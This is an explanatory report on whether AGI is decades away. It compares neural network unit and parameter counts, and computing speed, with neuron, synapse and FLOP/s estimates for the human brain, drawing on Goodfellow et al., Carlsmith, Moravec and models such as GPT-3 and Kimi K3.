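# Whether artificial general intelligence is decades away, and what comparing neural networks with brains says about it

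## What is being forecast, and how can a brain comparison give a date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate when AGI will arrive, and one of the oldest methods compares machines with the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence available to examine. Computers and artificial neural networks have grown fairly steadily in size, so researchers can estimate a date by extending that growth until it reaches the size of the brain.

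A date based on a brain comparison is only as reliable as its definition of AGI and its measure of size.

### What counts as AGI

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the year a forecaster gives for AGI depends on which piece the forecaster counts as its arrival.

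Part of the trouble is that the term "AGI" covers two qualities that vary independently, generality and level of ability. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, uses the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman ability with no generality. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before the current boom, still does not call today's systems AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

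"Human level" is no firmer. Humans differ enormously from one another, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks, a way of adding up abilities, or a budget of resources within which to compare a person and a machine. Forecasters get round this by stipulation. These are the definitions behind most of the dates in circulation:

- OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
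- High-level machine intelligence is the term that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put to AI researchers. It arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service.
- Full automation of labor, from the same survey, arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
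- The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and running it may cost at most five times the equivalent human labor.
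- Transformative AI changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, and note that forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Other groups use different thresholds. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

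The Forecasting Research Institute's definition specifies which humans, which tasks and what cost, all of which "human level" leaves open. It excludes physical work, so a system that could not wire a house might meet it but would not count as high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The survey's 50 percent dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, even though the two look almost equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

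Unlike the rest, transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when measurable social change begins. When American factories electrified, two to four decades passed between first adoption and productivity gains across the sector. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. But software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the gap may be much shorter for AI.

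Some of the disagreement about dates is about what the term "AGI" means. In 2023 a research team announced that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people in the ensuing dispute largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. But fixing the definition does not produce consensus. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

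### What a timeline says

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The most useful kind spreads probabilities over years. Grace and colleagues, for instance, collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, and then averaged the curves.

The median of such a forecast is the year by which the probability reaches 50 percent. It isn't necessarily the most likely single year, and it doesn't show how spread out the probability is. Two forecasters can share a median of 2050 even if one is nearly sure AGI will arrive in the 2040s or 2050s and the other wouldn't be surprised by 2030 or 2100.

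Some medians also carry a condition that drops out in the retelling. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives the unconditional figures:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent
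- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 percent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent

On these numbers, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, though the multiplication is rough because each figure is a separate median across the panel. Someone who holds this view thinks AGI is more likely than not to be decades away, but still sees a 20% chance that it arrives within thirteen years.

### Units and neurons, parameters and synapses

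The machines in the comparison are mostly artificial neural networks. The basic element of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron, which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes one number on:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is a simple function. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that change when it learns. There are far more parameters than units. If each of 1,000 units feeds each of 1,000 units in the next layer, those connections alone have a million weights.

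The unit's biological counterpart is the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out electrical pulses. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, though Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify this figure and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Neurons influence one another through synapses. The brain has hundreds of trillions of these, according to *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity*. At most synapses, a pulse in the sending neuron releases a chemical into a narrow gap, and receptors on the receiving neuron respond to it.

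Synapses also change with use, so they store information as well as transmit it. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes this double role as essential to how brain networks function. A parameter likewise scales a passing signal and stores a little of what the network has learned, which is why people usually pair parameters with synapses. The pairing is loose because a parameter is a single number, whereas a synapse is a living structure with its own supply of chemicals and its own ways of changing.

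The comparison depends a good deal on whether one matches neurons with units or synapses with parameters. The brain has thousands of synapses per neuron, and artificial networks have a quite different ratio of parameters to units, so a network may be close to the brain on one count and far from it on the other.

### Running a network and training it

The other way to compare a machine with a brain is by how much computation each does. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures the rate, in operations per second.

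Running a network means giving it an input and computing the output while the parameters stay fixed. During training, which comes earlier, software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly. It then repeats this with the next example, up to trillions of times.

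For an ordinary language model, a rule of thumb puts running at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) and training at about 6. Take a small model with a billion parameters. Each token costs about 2 billion FLOP to process. Training the model on 20 billion tokens costs

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would finish the training in about 33 hours, and would then take two millionths of a second per token to run the trained model. Training a frontier model takes far more computation. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing.

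Running a neural network corresponds to a brain's activity from one second to the next, which we can at least try to express in FLOP/s. Training has no obvious counterpart. It might correspond to a childhood or to the whole of evolution, which differ by many factors of ten in the computation they involved.

### From a size to a date

With these terms in place, the argument from brain size is short:

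1. General intelligence needs a system of roughly the brain's scale. Call that B.
2. The largest machines today have scale N, in the same unit.
3. The scale of machines doubles every T years and will go on doing so.
4. So machines reach the brain's scale, and with it general intelligence, in T × log₂(B ÷ N) years.

The formula follows from premise 3. After t years the machines have scale N × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the expression in line 4. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from N to B.

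As an example with invented numbers, suppose the brain has scale 100 billion, the largest machine has scale 100 million, and machines double in scale every two years. The brain is then 1,000 times larger. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so machines would match the brain's scale in about 20 years.

The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the brain's size, which enters the calculation through a logarithm. The wait becomes 30 years if the doubling time is three years, and 10 if it is one. Goriely's whole range, from 61 to 99 billion neurons, amounts to 0.7 of a doubling, or less than a year and a half in this example. Even a tenfold error in B moves the date by less than seven years. A millionfold error would move it by 40 years, however, and errors that large are possible when people guess how much computation a brain performs instead of counting its cells.

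The forecast depends mostly on premise 1. "Needs" could mean that nothing smaller than a brain will do, so that the formula gives the earliest possible date for AGI. It could also mean that brain scale is enough, so that the formula gives something like a latest date. One has to believe both to get an actual date of arrival. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to asserting both in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998): "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." His doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held nearly the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough, and that the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, the formula can't date AGI even if its arithmetic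 is correct.

### Three different claims

People who cite brain comparisons often run together three predictions:

- Size parity: a network has as many units as the brain has neurons, or as many parameters as it has synapses. The 2016 projection that pointed to the 2050s is a claim about size parity, in neurons.
- Compute parity: hardware performs as many operations per second as the brain's activity is worth. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put this question in the title.
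- The arrival of AGI, under whichever definition the forecaster has chosen.

Any one of these can happen without the others. A computer with enough memory could run a brain-sized network at a thousandth of the brain's speed, which would be size parity without compute parity. A supercomputer could match the brain's FLOP/s but be used only for weather forecasting, which would be compute parity without size parity or AGI. AGI might come before either kind of parity, if engineers find methods more efficient than the brain's, or long after both, if the breakthroughs McCarthy thought were needed take a long time.

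Some early writers, such as Bostrom (1998) in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated the brain's processing power, the time until hardware matches it and the ways of creating the software as separate topics. Creating the software also depends on hardware, because the network has to be trained, and a machine that can easily run a brain-sized network may be far too weak to train one. But the amount of computing that goes into a system does not by itself determine what the system can do, as Sarma and colleagues point out about legal thresholds that use training compute as a stand-in for AGI.

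## Where did the 2050s date for brain-sized networks come from, and has it held?

The projection that neural networks would reach the size of the brain in the 2050s comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* (2016), for years the standard textbook on neural networks. It appears in a few paragraphs of the introductory chapter, where they try to explain why neural networks had begun to work so well after decades of disappointment. They attribute this partly to computers finally being able to run much larger networks.

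### The passage in the textbook

The textbook has a graph of the number of units in 20 networks, from the perceptron of around 1960 to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of 2014. The graph also marks the number of neurons in animals from roundworms to humans. The networks of 2016 were still smaller than a frog's nervous system, though the people who ran them considered them large. Networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since researchers introduced hidden units, the units between a network's input and its output. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville expected this growth to continue for decades, and wrote that unless new technologies allowed faster scaling, networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain "until at least the 2050s".

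A second graph shows connections per neuron, where the gap between networks and brains was much smaller. Networks had been within a factor of ten of mammalian brains for decades, and some had nearly as many connections per unit as a cat has per neuron. Hardware once limited this number, but by 2016 it was mostly a design choice.

The passage gives no date for AGI. A reader could easily infer one, though, because the textbook also says that larger networks do better on more complex tasks, and that networks with fewer neurons than a leech could hardly have been expected to solve sophisticated problems.

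Even as a claim about size, the projection is more cautious than people usually suggest. "At least" makes the 2050s the earliest date, unless new technology brings it forward. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville also warned that a biological neuron may compute something more complicated than an artificial unit does, which would make the brain effectively larger than their graph shows.

### Reproducing the date

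The trend stood at about a million units in 2015, and the human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons. The calculation is then:

- ratio: 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁵
- doublings: log₂(10⁵) ≈ 16.6
- wait: 16.6 × 2.4 ≈ 40 years, which gives 2055

Using 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion brings the date forward by only six months. But networks would reach the brain's size in 2048 if they doubled every two years, and in 2065 if they doubled every three.

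### Counting units in later models

AI companies often publish the number of parameters in a model but hardly ever the number of units, so one has to work it out from the layer sizes. Today's large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each layer has two main parts. One part, attention, combines information from different tokens. The other, the feed-forward block, passes the numbers that represent one token through a wide layer of hidden units and converts the result back to the original format. Those hidden units are the closest match to the textbook's units, since each computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it. A reasonable rule is to count every feed-forward hidden unit once and ignore everything else. Counting the outputs of the other steps as well would roughly double or triple the totals, equivalent to two to four years of growth on the textbook's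 trend.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first made very large language models famous. It has 96 layers, each with 49,152 feed-forward units:

96 × 49,152 ≈ 4.7 million units.

The trend predicts 2^(5 ÷ 2.4) million ≈ 4.2 million for 2020, which is a good match, especially since the textbook predates the transformer.

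The largest recent models are harder to compare with brains by size, because most of them use a design called mixture of experts. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this design replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a gating function that sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model therefore has two sizes, that of the whole network and that of the part used for any one token.

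Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test case. It was the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) when it came out in July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot has also published its layer sizes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, lists 93 layers, one of them with an ordinary undivided block. Each of the other 92 has 896 experts, of which 16 work on a given token, plus two shared experts that work on every token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden units. Leaving out the one ordinary layer, which barely affects the result:

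- all units: 92 × 898 × 3,072 ≈ 254 million
- units active per token: 92 × 18 × 3,072 ≈ 5.1 million

The first figure can be checked against the model's parameter count. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper about running the model efficiently, says that each expert takes in 3,584 numbers, connects them to its hidden units through two separate sets of weights, and uses a third set to produce 3,584 output numbers. Each hidden unit therefore has 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 weights. Multiplying this by the number of hidden units in the 896 selectable experts in each of the 92 layers gives 2.72 trillion parameters. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese news article on how Moonshot trained the model, gives K3's total as 2.78 trillion, so nearly all of its parameters are in these experts, as the count assumes.

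The textbook's trend predicts about 24 million units for 2026. K3 has ten times as many, a level the trend would not reach until 2034, so by total units it is eight years ahead of schedule. But the number of units active per token is only a fifth of the prediction, a level the trend passed around 2020, so by that count K3 is almost six years behind.

The previous generation also has more units in total than predicted, but fewer active at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a 2025 model with 61 layers, all but one of which are divided into 384 experts of 2,048 units each. A configuration file for the closely related K2.5 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists one shared expert and eight selected ones. Together, these figures give 47 million units in all, against a prediction of 18 million, with only 1.1 million active at a time.

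The total count seems fairer for comparing sizes, because an expert that is idle for one token still stores part of what the model has learned, and the brain's 86 billion neurons include silent ones. Between GPT-3 and K3 the total doubled about every 13 months, and at that pace it would reach 10¹¹ around 2036. If it grew from K3 at the textbook's slower pace, it would get there around 2047. The active count hardly changed between GPT-3 and K3. If it started doubling every 2.4 years again, it would reach 10¹¹ around 2061.

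But the 2036 date deserves little weight, because the number of units did not rise steadily to K3's level. It jumped as soon as someone built a very sparse model, and designers have since chosen how large to make it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described a Google research model with 2,048 experts per layer and 1.6 trillion parameters. By the same counting rule, that model had about 377 million units, about 50% more than K3, though it sent each token to only one expert per layer. The textbook made an exception for new technologies that enable faster scaling, and mixture of experts probably qualifies.

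Another problem with the counting rule is that a network's size depends on whether neurons that share weights are counted separately. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes one of the networks on the textbook's graphs, an image recognizer with 650,000 neurons. It is a convolutional network, which applies each small set of weights at every position in an image, and the 650,000 figure counts a separate neuron for each position. Counting each set of weights only once would give about 10,600.

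A language model also applies the same weights at many positions, one for each token in its text. GPT-3 can handle 2,048 tokens at a time, so counting units separately at each position, as the 650,000 figure does, gives it almost 10 billion. By that count, networks already have more units than the brain has neurons, because K3 can handle about a million tokens, which gives it 5.3 trillion units, or fifty times the number of neurons in a human brain.

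This way of counting doesn't suit text very well. Positions in an image exist side by side, and an eye has separate cells for separate spots. A language model generates one token after another and reuses the same units each time, so those units should be counted once, just as a neuron that fires twice is counted once. But when the model processes a long document, the hardware handles many tokens at once, so the argument for leaving out the copies isn't conclusive.

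### Parameters against synapses

The other way to compare sizes is to match parameters with synapses, of which the brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The table gives both unit and parameter counts. For the language models, each unit is counted once, not once per token position.

| Network | Year | Units | Textbook trend | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's image network | 2012 | 650,000 (by position) | 420,000 | 60 million |
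| GPT-3 | 2020 | 4.7 million | 4.2 million | 175 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 47 million (1.1 million active) | 18 million | 1 trillion (32 billion active) |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 254 million (5.1 million active) | 24 million | 2.78 trillion (104 billion active) |
| Human brain | | about 10¹¹ neurons | | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |

The 2012 image network was about 150,000 times smaller than the brain in units but at least 1.7 million times smaller in parameters. GPT-3, by contrast, was further from the brain in units (21,000 times smaller) than in parameters (570 to 5,700 times smaller). The image network reused each weight at many positions, whereas a language model gives each unit thousands of its own weights.

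K3 is about 400 times smaller than the brain in units and between 36 and 360 times smaller in parameters, depending on how many synapses the brain has. The two counts may therefore nearly agree or differ by a factor of 11. If only the active part of the model counts, the gap in units grows to 20,000 times. Together, these counts make K3 between 36 and 20,000 times smaller than a brain. On the textbook's trend, the largest gap would take 22 years longer to close than the smallest, and this range doesn't include counts by position.

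Parameters also give their own dates. From GPT-3 to K3 they doubled about every year and a half, which would take open models to 10¹⁴ around 2034 and to 10¹⁵ around 2040. (The comparison has to rely on open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best ones, which may be larger.)

In 2020 these dates would have looked far too late. Parameter counts had been doubling about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, networks would reach 100 trillion parameters in 2026, matching the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain.

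### Why parameter growth changed course

Researchers could have built much bigger networks sooner. According to 华尔街见闻, Nvidia ran training steps on a trillion-parameter model in 2021, using 3,072 of its chips, without the mixture-of-experts design that reduces computation. The main change was in researchers' view of how best to use computing power.

Early advice on training language models favored making the model larger over giving it more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out how a model's error falls with more parameters, data and compute. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much training compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this pattern, with 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of training text, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

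*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that advice. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. For each level of compute, they looked for the combination of model size and amount of text that gave the lowest error. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion, and it did better on most tests.

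The consequence for size follows from the rule of thumb that training costs 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute:

C = 6ND, and with D = 20N, C = 120N², so N = √(C ÷ 120).

GPT-3's training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives 51 billion parameters for that budget, so GPT-3 was more than three times as large as it should have been. The formula also slows all later growth, because the number of parameters rises only with the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute justifies ten times as many parameters, compared with thirty times as many under the 2020 advice.

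The formula counts only the cost of training. A company also pays for every token its customers use, and that cost rises with the number of active parameters, so it often makes sense to train a small model on far more tokens than the formula gives. Meta trained the smallest version of its 2024 model Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

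Mixture of experts then let total size grow again without a matching rise in computation. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes it as the main way that commercial systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it, and gives the example of Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for each token. The method is inconvenient because chips handle irregular memory access badly, and engineers have to stop a few popular experts from becoming bottlenecks.

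Mixtral has only eight experts in each layer. With so few, the experts tend to learn the same common skills, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), and designers responded by using many smaller ones. K3 goes further with a technique from *LatentMoE* (2026). It compresses the 7,168 numbers that represent a token to 3,584 before they reach the experts. This reduces the weights to load and the traffic between chips, and the designers use the savings to add more experts. By the *LatentMoE* recipe, halving the count allows twice as many experts, and so twice as many units, at about the same running cost. A single design decision can thus produce a doubling that took 2.4 years on the textbook's trend.

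Developers have also spent a larger share of their money on training that doesn't change a model's size. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as its predecessor, K3, and the same 104 billion active ones. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology site, that Moonshot built it by giving K3 large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on how real users' tasks turn out, Moonshot's margin over the average model rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. The gain didn't come from a larger network, though some of it might have come from a change Moonshot made to the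 attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers, which Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

These models use fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters on every token, while K3 uses 104 billion. Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that the French company Mistral introduced in October 2026, uses 49 billion (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

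### How many units is one neuron worth?

All the unit counts so far treat one unit as equivalent to one neuron, an assumption Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville already doubted. Five years later, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) measured how large a network must be to imitate a single neuron.

They used a detailed computer simulation of one cell from a rat's cortex, a large pyramidal neuron that receives its inputs on long branches called dendrites. They sent random pulses into its 1,278 synapses and recorded when the cell fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the firing, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. Predicting it closely took a network of five to eight layers. One that did well had seven layers of 128 units each, or about 900 units for one neuron.

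Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They let current through only when the voltage around them is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen one another. Each branch therefore does some computing before the cell body adds up the results. When Beniaguev and colleagues took these receptors out of the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the cell.

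If every neuron counts as 900 units, the brain's equivalent size is 9 × 10¹³ units. Reaching it would take another 9.8 doublings on the textbook's trend, which moves parity from 2055 to the late 2070s. Comparing parameters with synapses runs into the same problem, because a network of that shape needs at least 260,000 weights to connect its layers, around 200 for every synapse of the simulated cell.

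The factor of 900 surely shouldn't be applied to the whole brain, though. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells, which have only about four inputs each and are very different from pyramidal neurons. Applying the factor only to the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives parity in about 2072.

Even that may overstate how much a neuron computes. The networks had to reproduce the cell's firing almost to the millisecond, and it isn't clear how much of that precision the brain needs. It would presumably also take many neurons to reproduce the exact arithmetic of one artificial unit, but that wouldn't make a unit worth many neurons. The figure of 900 is best read as the number of units needed to copy a neuron with this particular method, and a smaller network that the three researchers didn't find might work as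 well.

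## How much computing does a brain do, and what dates did early estimates give?

One neuron may be equivalent to anything from one artificial unit to several hundred, so counting neurons isn't enough to tell how large a machine has to be. Researchers can instead estimate how much computation the brain does, in FLOP/s, and compare that with the speed of computers. Nobody can measure this directly, because neurons don't add and multiply numbers, but researchers can estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does.

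The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He looked for a computing speed that would be *enough*, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a brain can. The minimum could be much lower, because engineers may find more efficient ways of doing what the brain does.

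Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. Those two numbers differ by a factor of a million, and neuroscientists don't agree on either. He used four methods:

| Method | What it measures | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
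| Functional | Computation that machines need to do the job of one part of the brain, scaled up to the whole | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The most computation that the brain's energy supply allows | at most about 10²² |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons, converted at a rate typical of computers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method starts from the brain's parts. What happens inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces the signals should reproduce the brain's abilities. The main signal is the spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends to its synapses. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

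- synapses: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- spikes reaching each synapse per second: 0.1 to 1
- FLOP for each spike at a synapse: 1 to 100

The low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷.

Neurons fire less often on average than many people assume. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but they can't all do so for long, because each spike uses energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated that the actual average in the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second.

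As for the third number, a spike at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can represent that with one addition. The addition needn't be very precise, since a synapse seems to store only a few bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. The upper figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. The largest one he could quantify is that the current through a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP.

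A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The simplest rule takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A popular model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells, takes about 10,000. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of how charged particles flow through a cell's membrane, take about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, these come to 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is as much as simulating the synapses takes, even though synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, because the model has to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second whether or not it fires.

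The matching ranges aren't independent, so they don't confirm each other. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike, noted what an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover, and rounded aggressively.

Learning might add a lot of computing or almost none. Simple rules for strengthening and weakening synapses take three to five FLOP per update, and the method that trains artificial networks roughly doubles or triples the computing needed to run them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning but counts this among his largest uncertainties. He expects the brain's other signals to add little. Neuropeptides, for example, are chemicals that spread slowly to whole groups of cells, and a neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3 percent as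 much energy as a neuron.

The choice to count computation per spike rather than per time step matters more than any of these details. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, as some brain simulations do, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before accounting for any complications. No one has proved that such frequent updates are unnecessary.

The method can also overestimate. Suppose someone applied it to a computer chip without knowing how the chip worked. Nvidia's V100, a common AI chip when Carlsmith was writing, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, which can switch about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per switch gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴. The estimate would be 200,000 times too high because it describes the chip at too fine a level.

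Spikes may be too fine a level of detail for the brain as well. Recordings suggest that a local network of thousands of neurons behaves as if only about ten quantities were changing, perhaps because many unreliable cells carry the same information. A digital computer doesn't need this redundancy. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, though he concedes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

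### One current chip against one brain

Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centers introduced in 2024, can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. This is 450 times the low end of the mechanistic range and 4.5 times Carlsmith's best guess. Matching the high end would take about 22 chips. On these estimates, a data center with 100,000 B200s has the raw speed of between 4,500 and 45 million brains.

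Storing the brain's synapses at one byte each would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes of memory. A B200 chip has 192 gigabytes, so this would require between 520 and 5,200 of them. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the speed of moving data are adequate, and he warns that one can't conclude from his figures that a particular computer could match a person.

Earlier writers didn't expect memory to be the bottleneck. In 1998 Moravec and Bostrom both observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and assumed this would continue. The B200 has one byte for every 23,000 operations per second. Enough memory to match a brain's storage is therefore still expensive, even though hardware that matches its speed is now cheap. The expense of memory is one reason networks remain smaller than brains by the counts in the previous section.

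### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method is to take a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do, measure how much computation that job takes, and scale the figure up to the size of the whole brain. This avoids having to work out what each synapse does.

Hans Moravec, the best-known user of this method, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibers, each of which reports on an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so its job takes

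10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which makes 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

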